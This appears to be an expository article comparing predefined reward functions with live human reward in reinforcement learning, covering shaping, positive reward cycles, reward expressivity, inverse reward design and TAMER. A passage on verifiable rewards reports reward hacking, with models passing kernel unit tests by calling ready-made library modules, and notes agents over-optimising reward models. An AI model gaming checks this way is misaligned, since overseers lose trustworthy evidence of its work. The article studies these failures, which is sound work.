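# Rewards from human teachers and reward functions written by experts in reinforcement learning

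## Two sources of reward: written in advance or given during training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts its behaviour shifts towards whatever has earned the most. Its successes, according to Knox's lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, include playing Go, chess and poker, cooling data centres and fine-tuning large language models.

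In reinforcement learning, an expert usually writes a rule for rewards before training begins, and a computer applies the rule to everything the agent does. Alternatively, a person watches the agent learn and presses a key when it does well or badly. A small example shows why the two methods are not interchangeable, even though both produce a stream of numbers.

### A robot four steps from its dock

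A robot stands on a straight path, with a wall at its back and a charging dock four steps ahead. In this example, the robot's *state* is its distance from the dock, from 4 steps to 0. In each state it has two *actions*, a step forward or a step back. Its *policy* is the rule that assigns an action to each state, and training consists of changing the policy.

Suppose a programmer supplies the reward. A *reward function* is a rule that assigns a number to each state, action or transition, and hers has one line: +1 for the step that reaches the dock, 0 for every other step. What the robot maximises is the *return*, the sum of rewards over time, with later ones counting for less:

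G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's value for each step it is delayed. With γ = 0.9, a robot that takes four forward steps receives rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0.9³ = 0.729. If it wastes two steps on the way, it receives the reward of 1 on the sixth step, and its return is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. The direct route has the higher return, even though the programmer didn't include speed in the reward function.

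At first the robot wanders and receives rewards of zero until it happens to reach the dock. The learning algorithm can then work backwards, assigning a value of 1 to a position one step away, 0.9 to a position two steps away, then 0.81, then 0.729. Working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a late reward is the *credit assignment problem*. This is partly why agents that start with no prior knowledge can need hundreds to hundreds of thousands of attempts.

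If γ is 1, the six-step run scores the same as the four-step run. To make the robot hurry, the programmer would have to give a reward of −1 for every step, so that the four-step run scores −4 and the six-step run scores −6. If γ is 0, the robot becomes a *myopic learner*, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Both actions earn no reward at distances 4, 3 and 2, so the programmer's original rule gives a myopic robot no reason to move.

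Suppose a person with two keys now replaces the rule. Knox and Stone (2014) used this arrangement in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, with one key worth +1 and the other −1. They told participants that faster pressing meant stronger feedback and that the agent could cope with small delays, but did not reveal the keys' numerical values. If the person presses the reward key when the robot steps forward and the punishment key when it steps back, forward earns +1 and back earns −1. The myopic learner, which failed under the rule, now goes forward until it docks.

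An agent trained by a person can ignore future rewards because the person has already considered the long-term effects of its behaviour. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, give the example of a checkers move that loses no piece but that a teacher punishes because she knows what it will lead to. They conjectured that human reward is a judgement of the long-term value of recent behaviour. A coded reward is more often one part of a total that the agent has to add up over time. If an agent adds up human rewards in the same way, it may keep repeating a loop of actions that earns praise (a *positive circuit*) and never reach its goal.

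Designers' choices of γ fit the conjecture. Knox and Stone observe that γ is rarely below 0.9 when programmers write the reward. Most earlier projects with human trainers used values between 0.7 and 0.9, and Knox and Stone's own earlier method used 0. One project used 0.99, but its time steps lasted five milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead counted for only 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, of its full value.

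### How the sources differ

*Predefined reward* is reward computed by a function or check that someone wrote before training began. *Live human reward* is reward that a person gives while watching or using the agent, by key press, rating or speech. People can also teach agents by demonstrating a task or giving advice in words. But Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* that someone who finds a task too hard to demonstrate can usually still recognise good behaviour.

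The most consequential difference is that a person's rewards can change in response to the robot's behavior, while a programmer's rule gives the same step the same reward on the first run and the thousandth. A person who rewarded the robot's first forward step may, twenty runs later, reward only docking. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) presented experiments in which people's feedback depended on the policy the agent was following at the time. Earlier algorithms had assumed that it did not. Knox and colleagues suggest that the standard can move either way, with a bored trainer accepting more and a pleasantly surprised one accepting less. Raising the standard can be good teaching, and animal trainers rely on it, but it also means that the agent must learn from a reward function that keeps changing.

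Another advantage of a written rule is that others can read it and reuse it, on a new agent or on behaviour that has never occurred. The closest equivalent for live reward is a recording. Knox and Stone took the logs of 19 people who had trained a simulated car to climb a hill, fitted a fixed reward function to each log, and trained new agents on those functions at various discount factors. They acknowledge that the 19 people had been responding to a myopic agent and might have pressed different keys for a different one.

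However, Arumugam and colleagues (2019) stress in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that a person giving reward during training doesn't need to program or understand how the agent works. Writing a reward function requires both programming and a valid definition of the reward. In many real problems, finding that definition is as hard as solving the problem itself, according to *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024).

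### The task and the quantity the agent maximises

Knox and Stone distinguish the task objective, which the person cares about, from the learning objective, which the algorithm maximises. The *task metric* measures success on the task, whether or not the agent trains on it. An agent can score perfectly on its learning objective and still fail at the task. A reward function is *valid* if the behaviour that maximises its return also scores best on the task metric.

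Suppose the robot's task metric is the number of steps to the dock. A reward of −1 per step makes the return the negative of that number, so maximizing the return minimizes the steps. Knox contrasts this with a rule that looks just as sensible, which gives 0 for a step in the right direction and −1 for any other, so that the return counts wrong steps. Both rules produce the same behaviour on the original path, but if someone moves the dock behind the robot, the second rule punishes the robot for approaching it. Unlike the first rule, which expresses the designer's goal, the second expresses her idea of how to reach it.

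Knox and Stone explain that when a learner is myopic (γ = 0), meaning it considers only immediate reward, the reward can encode a policy but no more general goal, so the trainer has to micromanage how the agent acts. At γ = 1, the reward can encode the goal without specifying how to reach it, so the agent may find a better route than the trainer knows, or a new route when the old one is blocked.

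Ranking the outcomes correctly does not guarantee validity either. In another of Knox's examples, a success earns 10, staying idle earns 0 and a crash earns −50. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above an agent that stays idle. The sizes of the rewards are therefore wrong for a stakeholder who would rather do nothing than accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash.

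When a trainer gives rewards during training, the task objective is in the trainer's head. Knox and Stone told participants what to teach, which gave the researchers an objective they could measure. Outside an experiment there may be no such stated objective, and Metz and colleagues note that where people judge by taste, a true reward function may not exist at all. The task and learning objectives also diverge at a different stage than they do with a written reward function. A designer can make a mistake when she turns her aim into numbers, while a trainer can press exactly the keys she intends and still get a bad result because the algorithm misinterprets them. Zhang and colleagues count correct interpretation of the signal among the method's main challenges.

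### Mixed cases

Live reward also costs time. Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, judged it prohibitively expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Their solution was a *reward model*, a function fitted to human judgements and then used as the reward. People compare pairs of behaviours, and the model learns scores that would explain their choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer a₁ to answer a₀ is

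P(a₁ preferred to a₀) = σ(R(a₁) − R(a₀)),

where R is the score and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of 2 points predicts that people choose the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback from a non-expert sufficed to learn most of the tasks Christiano and colleagues tried. They also found that collecting comparisons throughout training kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the model.

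Learning from a model of human feedback is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to make language models helpful in conversation. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) calls the reward from such a model at best a proxy, which the agent can over-optimise. This method overlaps with live reward, since Knox and Stone's agents also learned from a model of the key presses, which the algorithm updated as the presses came in.

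Reward code written by a language model is closer to the programmer's rule. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma and colleagues had a language model write a reward function, trained an agent on it, and gave the model a summary of the training so that it could revise the code. The resulting rewards equalled or beat human-written ones on every task in one set of robot simulations and on 15 of 20 in another. However, as *GRACE* (2025) notes, Eureka assumes access to a ground-truth reward for judging each draft, so someone must still have defined success formally. Newer variants need less training. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one that revises the code without a new training run each time.

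A *verifiable reward* is a predefined reward based on an automatic check, such as a test suite or an answer key. For mathematics problems, it often has two terms, one for a correct final answer and one for the required format (*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). The name dates from the autumn of 2024, and Lambert now places the method among the main areas of innovation in language-model training. A verifiable reward is still a written rule and can fail in the same ways as other written rules. *TritonRL* (2025) describes models that were required to write custom kernels, which are small programs for graphics chips, but passed the unit tests by calling ready-made library modules instead. This is *reward hacking*, which means earning high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

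Many tasks have no answer key, so developers write a rubric, a list of criteria, and a second language model scores each output against it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) combines such a judge with a rule-based check in a ratio of nine to one, using the check to guard against reward hacking. *RLBFF* (2025), from Nvidia researchers, instead turns written human feedback into yes-or-no verdicts on single principles, such as whether code is readable, and trains a reward model on those verdicts.

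| Signal | Who sets the standard | When | Shifts with the agent's behaviour? | Open to reading and rerunning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded rule | Programmer | Before training | No | Both |
| Verifiable reward | Writer of the tests or answer key | Before training | No | Both |
| Reward code from a language model | The model, checked against a human-defined measure in *Eureka* | Before each training run | Between runs | Both |
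| Rubric with a language-model judge | Writer of the criteria | Before training | Only if someone rewrites the rubric | Criteria readable, scoring opaque |
| Reward model | People who compare outputs | Before or during training | Only while people keep comparing | Rerunning only |
| Live human reward | Person watching | During training | Yes | Neither, apart from a log |

### What each kind of evidence can show

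Formal analysis starts from a reward function and a discount factor and derives what an ideal learner would do. The result holds for any algorithm that maximises return. Analysis can prove that a certain pattern of praise would trap a robot in a loop, but finding out whether people praise in that pattern requires studying people.

When an agent fails, the reward may have been bad, or the agent may have learned badly from a good one. Careful experiments can separate these explanations. Knox and Stone used a grid of only 30 cells, small enough for their algorithm to recompute its plan about 40 times per step. The agent almost always did what was best by its current reward, so they could attribute poor task performance to the learning objective. Because few real tasks are so small, they then ran further experiments with weaker planners.

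Because volunteers are slow, many researchers simulate teachers, often by computing feedback from a coded reward. Two studies from 2026 compared these simulated teachers with real people. *Q-OIL* (2026) had eight participants supervise a simulated robot. Contrary to what earlier simulations had assumed, they took over when progress seemed slow, and their corrections were suboptimal. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight raters often gave different ratings to behaviours that a coded reward scored about the same, yet agents trained on human ratings performed nearly as well as agents trained on simulated ones. Simulated teachers can apparently differ from real ones and still roughly predict the final result, though sixteen participants are too few to show how often this happens.

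The most direct test trains agents on the same task with each kind of reward and scores them by the same task metric. Even this test is hard to make fair, because the two rewards can need different learner settings. A discount factor of 0 suits the person with two keys but severely hampers learning from the rule that gives reward only at the dock. An experimenter who uses the same learner for both may therefore have already determined which reward does better.

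Deployed systems operate at large scale and with real consequences, but they rarely have a control group. Lambert describes a language model's training after the initial phase as a long sequence of stages, some using human preferences and others using verifiable rewards. When such a model misbehaves, outsiders can document the error far more easily than they can trace it to one source of reward.

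## What theory says about reward functions written in advance

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, advise designers to reward what they want achieved and leave the method to the agent. In their example, a chess program should receive +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with nothing for captures, because a program rewarded for captures may learn to take pieces even when that loses the game. Knox notes that Russell and Norvig's general textbook on AI gives this advice in nearly the same words. Sutton and Barto add that a designer who knows something about good play can build that knowledge into the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates.

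Designers depart from this advice because an agent can't learn from a reward it never receives. With the wall at its back, the docking robot takes 20 steps on average to reach the dock four steps away if it picks its steps at random. On a path of n steps the average is n(n + 1), so a dock 40 steps away takes 1,640 steps and a dock 400 steps away about 160,000. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the reward that defines a task from the "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn it. Adding rewards for intermediate steps to make learning faster is called *shaping*. It can cause problems because the agent counts the added rewards in its return like any others.

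### A loop worth more than finishing

Suppose the robot's programmer gets tired of waiting and writes a new rule, under which a step forward earns +1 and a step back earns −0.5. It looks harmless, and a myopic robot would indeed walk straight to the dock. But consider a robot that looks further ahead and stands one step from the dock. If it finishes, it earns 1 and the run ends. If it steps back, forward, back and forward again for ever, it earns

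−0.5 + γ − 0.5γ² + γ³ − …

Stepping back and then forward earns γ − 0.5, and each repetition counts γ² times as much as the one before, so the whole series adds up to (γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ²).

| Discount factor γ | Finishing now | Stepping back and forth for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 |
| 1 | 1 | No upper limit |

The two options give equal returns when γ² + γ = 1.5, or γ ≈ 0.82. Above that value, a robot that maximises its return never docks. If a programmer tested her reward function at γ = 0.75 and later raised γ to 0.99, the robot would stop docking even though the reward function had not changed.

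This loop is a positive circuit, and Knox and Stone give the general argument. An agent stops receiving reward once it reaches the goal, so at γ = 1 any loop with a positive total reward is worth more than any finite reward for reaching the goal. When γ is below 1, the loop's value is finite but can still be large. At γ = 0.99, an average reward of 0.5 per step is worth about 50. The robot's loop averages about 0.25 per step, which is why it is worth 24.6. Although the argument came from work on written rewards, most of the people who trained agents in Knox and Stone's first grid experiment also created positive circuits.

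One way to make the robot finish is to raise the reward for the final step. That reward must exceed 24.6 at γ = 0.99 and about 250 at γ = 0.999, and at γ = 1 no finite reward is enough. Knox also warns that some learning algorithms clip large rewards before using them. Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 would undo this repair. Another option is to increase the penalty for stepping back. At γ = 0.99 the penalty has to be just over 0.97, nearly as large as the reward for stepping forward. With no penalty, the robot stops finishing at any γ above about 0.62.

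The same rule can be right at one discount factor and wrong at another, so it matters which discount factor is used to judge it. Knox distinguishes the task's discount factor from the one an engineer sets inside the algorithm to keep learning stable. The second is often lower, and its effects are easy to underestimate. A driving program often acts ten times a second, and at γ = 0.99 a reward 23 seconds ahead counts for a tenth of its value and one 46 seconds ahead for a hundredth. Knox recommends defining every task that has an end without discounting, whatever discount factor the algorithm uses. By that standard, the programmer's new rule is invalid even if her robot docks perfectly at a discount factor of 0.75.

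Researchers met this problem in practice long before anyone named it after circuits. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on shaping, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 account of teaching a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres' radius around its starting point. (Trajectories from a simulated bicycle of Randløv's now decorate the cover of Sutton and Barto's book.)

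### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that designers can add rewards for progress without this risk if the rewards have a particular form. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which can be any guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

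γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent thus gains when it moves to a more promising state and pays when it moves back. Over a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, the additions to the return are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The term γΦ(s₁) is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, as does every later term except the last. If the path ends at a goal with potential 0, the last term is zero. If the path never ends and γ is below 1, the last term shrinks towards zero. In both cases only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from that state therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. The same holds when chance affects the outcome, because the average over paths shifts by the same constant. Klassen notes that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

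For the docking robot, suppose the potential is minus the distance to the dock, so that it is −2 two steps away, −1 one step away and 0 at the dock. Suppose also that docking still earns the original reward of 1 and that γ is 0.99. A robot one step from the dock now earns 0.99 × 0 + 1 = 1 in shaping for the final step, plus 1 for docking, for a total of 2. If it steps back, it earns 0.99 × (−2) + 1 = −0.98, and stepping forward again earns 0.99 × (−1) + 2 = 1.01. After discounting, one trip back and forth still earns about 0.02, but an endless series of such trips adds up to exactly 1, which is half the total for docking and the same shaping reward that the robot would have collected by finishing. The main change from the rule that failed is that a step back earns −0.98 instead of −0.5.

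The best potential is the true value of each state, meaning the highest return an agent can earn from there. Klassen observes that this choice would make learning easy. In the robot example, suppose the programmer sets γ to 0.9 and uses the true values as potentials (1 at one step from the dock, falling to 0.729 at four). Every step forward then earns a total of exactly 0 and every step back earns less than 0, so even a myopic robot would choose correctly. The programmer has judged the long-term consequences in advance, as a human trainer may do during training, but if she knew the true values, she would already have solved the task.

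In practice she has to estimate them. For a grid in which moves went as intended about 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues set the potential to minus the number of steps to the goal, divided by 0.8. For a grid in which the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, they based the potential on how many flags it had already collected. A poor estimate doesn't change which policy is best, though it may slow the agent's learning.

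Ng and colleagues also showed that the form is necessary. Any other added reward will make the agent's best policy wrong in some environment, unless the designer can assume something about the environment in advance. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) found that this holds even when the designer knows certain things about how actions lead from state to state. A penalty of 0.98 on every step back might be safe on the robot's short path, but the programmer would have to check, and check again whenever the path or γ changed.

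Knox notes that multiplying all rewards by the same positive number never changes the best policy, but adding the same number to all of them can change it unless every possible run has the same length. For example, if 2 is added to each reward under the valid rule of −1 per step, without discounting, the robot earns +1 for every step and therefore earns more the longer it stays away from the dock.

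Potential-based shaping has its own conditions, which Knox says designers often overlook. The proof assumes that the agent stores a separate value for each state, while modern systems usually estimate values with a neural network. When γ = 1, Klassen's version also assumes that every policy eventually reaches the end, which rules out a robot that can step back and forth forever. According to Knox, whether even safe shaping is desirable remains controversial. He cites Wiewiora's result that shaping with a potential is equivalent to using that potential as the agent's initial value estimates, which is one of the two places where Sutton and Barto had told designers to put their knowledge.

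Knox recommends writing a valid reward function first and keeping any shaping in a separate one. The designer can then plot both returns during training. If the shaped return keeps rising while the true return stays flat, the agent is collecting shaping rewards without getting better at the task. Most published problems have only one reward function with the shaping already mixed in, which makes this comparison impossible.

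### Tasks that no reward function captures

Shaping with a potential preserves the original reward function's ranking of policies, even if that ranking is wrong. The assumption that a designer who thinks hard enough can always find a reward function that ranks policies correctly is called the *reward hypothesis*. It holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal.

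Abel and colleagues examined whether *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, can express every task. Nearly all written reward functions in the field are of this kind. The researchers defined a task in three ways, as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths an agent might take. For each definition, they proved that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

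The proof is easiest to follow in a small case. Suppose a robot alternates between two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and presses one button per visit. Its owner wants it to press different colours in the two rooms and doesn't mind which colour goes where. The return is a sum of what the robot earns in the first room and what it earns in the second. It follows that

V(red, blue) + V(blue, red) = V(red, red) + V(blue, blue),

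since each side contains the reward for every button exactly once. If the two policies the owner likes both earn the maximum, the two she dislikes must earn the maximum as well. No choice of numbers avoids this.

It sometimes helps to drop the requirement that all acceptable policies be equally good. Suppose the owner objects only to the robot pressing blue in both rooms. No reward function can make the other three policies equal to each other and better than that one, but a small penalty on each blue button ranks all three above it. She must then accept that the robot will favour red in both rooms.

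Abel and colleagues give a more natural example, a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A reward that depends only on position and action cannot reflect whether the robot has turned. The designer can fix this by adding the previous direction to the state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) therefore stresses that the limit concerns a reward function together with a description of the world. It also points out that one of the counterexamples depends on a state that the agent never reaches. The two policies therefore behave identically, and few designers would mind being unable to separate them.

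Adding history to the state makes the number of possible states grow rapidly with the length of the history. An alternative is to use several reward signals at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some combination of signals can pick out any given set of deterministic policies, but it provides no procedure for finding those signals.

Abel and colleagues tested how often a task has no reward function that fits it. They drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, in tiny environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no fitting reward function, and the share that did have one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The experiment shows that the failures aren't confined to a few contrived cases, but because people don't choose tasks at random, it is weak evidence of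 how often a working designer will run into one.

Their positive result may be more useful. For any small, fully known environment, an efficient algorithm either finds a reward function for the task or reports that none exists. It calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state, does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action, and solves for rewards that give the acceptable policies a higher total.

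The researchers tested their computed rewards on a textbook grid with a goal, a fire and a floor so slippery that the agent slid sideways on 35% of its moves. The usual reward function, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, follows Sutton and Barto's advice exactly. The researchers wanted an extremely cautious agent that would never choose a move that could end in the fire, even if this meant waiting for a lucky slip to make progress. Agents trained on the usual rewards learned something close to this behavior but never quite matched it, whereas agents trained on the computed rewards learned it quickly. Rewarding only outcomes doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, so a designer who chose +1 and −1 had set that level without noticing.

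The algorithm needs a complete description of the environment, and this need is fundamental. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a valid reward function in each of several environments but none that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment her agent will operate in may therefore be unable to write a valid reward function, however carefully she tests it in the current one.

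### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who tests a reward function thoroughly and then sends her robot somewhere new. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt paths, and her reward function works well on both. The robot then reaches lava, which Alice never thought of, so her reward function gives lava an arbitrary value or none, and the robot drives straight into it.

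They propose that the robot treat Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wants, and interpret it in light of the places she had in mind when she wrote it. They compare this to conversation. A listener who hears "some of the apples are red" concludes that not all of them are, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all".

The central assumption is that a designer is likely to write a given reward function to the extent that it produces behaviour she truly values in the training environment. In symbols,

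P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is the true value, in the training environment, of the behaviour that the written reward produces, and β measures how good the designer is at her job. Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward).

In a simple example, Alice can write only two reward functions, one that sends the robot along a dirt path and one that sends it across the grass, and she writes the first. The robot compares two hypotheses, that the dirt route is truly worth 2 points more to her and that the grass route is. With β = 1, she would write the dirt version with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88, under the first hypothesis and about 0.12 under the second. If the robot started by giving the two hypotheses equal probability, it now gives a probability of about 0.88 that she prefers dirt.

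Training included no lava, so each route has the same value whether or not Alice minds lava, and her choice of reward function is equally likely either way. The robot therefore remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start. The method is meant to leave the robot confident about grass and uncertain about lava, even though the reward function assigns a definite number to both.

Real problems have far more than two possible reward functions. To do the calculation exactly, the robot would have to work out the best behaviour for every reward function Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore approximate it, either by sampling some of the alternatives or by treating the behaviour her reward produces in training as expert demonstrations.

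A robot that is uncertain about the reward can still enter the lava if it maximises the average over all the possibilities, because it then behaves as though that average were the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot choose the path with the best worst case across a sample of plausible reward functions. If some of those functions heavily penalise lava, a path through lava has a terrible worst case. Comparing rewards across the functions also requires a common reference point for zero, and the results varied noticeably with the one they chose.

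They tested the method on simulated maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements per square. With the method, it entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally. It also coped better with a form of reward hacking. Two sensors had agreed about the terrain during training, but in the test one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The robot using the method went where both sensors agreed, whereas taking the reward literally could lead a robot to the lava. All the methods did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier that first sorted each square into a known type, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target before the robot could take any uncertainty into account.

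Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this caution is indiscriminate, since a robot that avoids lava because it is new will also avoid a giant pot of gold. They suggest that the robot should ask the designer when in doubt. They also considered only rewards that are weighted sums of features, so the calculation cannot find what Alice wants if no such sum comes close to it.

The method depends more deeply on its model of the designer. With β = 3 instead of 1, the robot in the two-route example would be 99.7% sure about the dirt instead of 88% on the same evidence, and if it overrates Alice, it will be too confident about everything she tested. The model also assumes that her reward works at least roughly in the training environment. Suppose she had written +1 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back, with γ at 0.99, and never run it. Her reward would make the robot loop endlessly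 in training, and the method would conclude that she probably wants the robot to loop. The method guards against situations she failed to foresee, but not against errors in the situations she did consider, which experts also make. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left such systematic errors to future work, along with tests on people, since their experiments used reward functions they had chosen themselves or drawn at random.

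*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) addresses a common problem in which a designer adjusts the reward to fix one environment and breaks another. Its method lets the designer write a separate reward function for each environment, then combines them by multiplying the evidence from each. In one study, 30 people recruited online adjusted sliders to design rewards for five small grid worlds, once with a separate reward for each world and once with a single reward for all five. Across that study and another with a simulated robot arm, separate design took 51% less time on average, and the shortfall from the best possible behaviour in new environments was 70% smaller.

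The participants were not experts and were reproducing a path the researchers showed them, so they never had to work out what they wanted. Multiplying the evidence assumes that mistakes in different environments are independent, and making the same mistake in all five would strengthen the evidence for the wrong reward function. The advantage of separate design was largest when each environment contained only some of the features that mattered. Otherwise it did about as well as writing one reward function for all the environments.

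## What theory says about rewards given by people

A programmer who writes a reward function knows the formula for the return, so she can work out what the agent will do with the numbers, but a trainer with two keys rarely has a formula in mind. Suppose the docking robot steps forward from a distance of 3 to a distance of 2, and its trainer presses the reward key once. She may mean that the step has earned a point, that forward is the right direction from there, or only that the robot is doing better than before. The designer of the learning algorithm has to choose one of these meanings beforehand, and the choice affects what the robot learns.

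Ho, Cushman and colleagues observe in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019) that in the simplest tasks, such as pressing one particular lever once, a learner that collects rewards and a learner that decodes signals will behave alike. They behave differently when one action leads to another, as on the robot's path.

### Praise as a quantity to maximise

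The simplest approach is to feed the key presses to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm as though a reward function had produced them. The algorithm uses the total value of the presses at each step as that step's reward and searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all possible runs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the probability of a run as the product of the probabilities of its starting state, each action under the policy, and each state that follows. The agent controls only the action probabilities, so it learns by changing them to make runs with more reward more likely.

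This calculation doesn't allow for a teacher using a press to comment on a single step. Ho and colleagues imagine an owner who wants her dog Fido to walk along a path into the house, and who gives him a biscuit for each step in the right direction. If Fido tries to maximise biscuits, he will walk up and down the path and never go in. His owner has created a positive circuit, like the one that kept the robot from docking.

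Ho and colleagues prove a general version of this. They define a positive reward cycle as a path that returns to its starting state, departs from the teacher's target policy at least once, and earns more discounted reward than the target policy would. An algorithm that maximises reward learns the policy that earns the most from every state. If a cycle exists, the target policy earns less than the maximum from at least one state, so the algorithm learns a different policy. The proof assumes that the teacher's feedback stays the same. Whether a pattern of praise contains a cycle also depends on the learner's discount factor, how far ahead it plans, and any rewards of its own, such as a dog's liking for a warm house. The teacher can break a cycle by punishing the backward steps harder or by praising the intermediate steps less.

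A learner of this kind also counts silence as a reward of zero. If an algorithm moves its estimate of an action's value a tenth of the way towards each new reward, an estimate of 1 falls to about 0.12 after 20 repetitions without praise. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) contrasts this with a toddler whose mother encourages her to open a box and then has to leave. The child keeps trying until the box opens, which she would have had no reason to do if she had wanted only the encouragement.

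Ho and colleagues distinguish reward from value. A reward belongs to one moment, and rewards needn't be consistent with each other. For example, someone who is lactose intolerant can enjoy ice cream and feel ill afterwards. A value predicts what will follow, so values have to be consistent. Opening a honey jar can't be worth much if reaching into it is worth nothing. They argue that feedback from another person works best as information about the value of an action.

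### Praise as a verdict on the action

Eight years earlier, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) had introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), an algorithm built on much the same idea. TAMER treats each press as a label on something the agent has just done, with the long-term effects already taken into account. The agent can then use supervised learning, which means learning to predict labels from examples, and no longer has to trace a late reward back through a long history.

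A TAMER agent keeps a model, Ĥ(s, a), of the reward its trainer would give for action a in state s. At each step it takes the action with the highest prediction. When a press of value h arrives, the agent computes the error

h − Ĥ(s, a)

and moves the model part of the way towards closing it. Suppose it closes a fifth of the gap each time and starts from zero. After one press of +1 for stepping forward, the prediction is 0.2, after two it is 0.36, and after three it is 0.49. It can approach 1 but never pass it. A thousand praised steps are therefore worth no more than one, and the robot has no reason to go round in circles. If the trainer presses nothing, the model stays as it is, since she may have stopped watching or may simply be satisfied.

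People take time to react, so a fast agent will have taken more actions before the trainer presses a button to reward it. Knox and Stone model the trainer's delay as a probability distribution and credit each recent step with the probability that the press was aimed at it. In their hill-climbing car task, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, and they assumed the delay was equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If a press comes just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, because it began less than 0.2 seconds earlier. The step before it overlaps the 0.4-second window for 0.1 seconds and gets a quarter of the credit. The two before that get three-eighths each. The agent then compares the reward with its prediction for this weighted combination of steps. In Tetris, the agent placed less than one piece a second, so trainers could respond to each placement separately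 and the credit didn't need to be spread.

Knox and Stone found that an agent that always takes the best-rated action usually still tries new ones, because a good trainer punishes a wrong action until its rating drops below that of some alternative. This fails when the trainer doesn't know about a better action.

The method depends on the trainer judging actions by their consequences. If the trainer waits until the robot docks to reward it, the robot learns only that the last step is good. It learns nothing about what to do at a distance of 4 from the dock, because it considers only the trainer's next button press.

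In 2014, Knox and Stone introduced a version that does look further. VI-TAMER learns the same model of the trainer and then plans on it with value iteration, a standard method that repeatedly updates the value of every state by the rule

V(s) = max over a of [Ĥ(s, a) + γ × the expected value of V in the next state].

The agent must know in advance where each action leads. Four processes run in parallel: one chooses actions, one divides incoming presses among recent steps, one updates the model of the trainer, and one keeps recalculating the values. At γ = 0, the future-reward term disappears and the method reduces to TAMER. At higher values of γ, the agent again adds up future praise, so positive circuits return. Steps without a press also affect learning again, because in the grid experiments the model learned from them with a label of 0, so a trainer who stopped pressing because she was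 satisfied would gradually weaken what she had taught.

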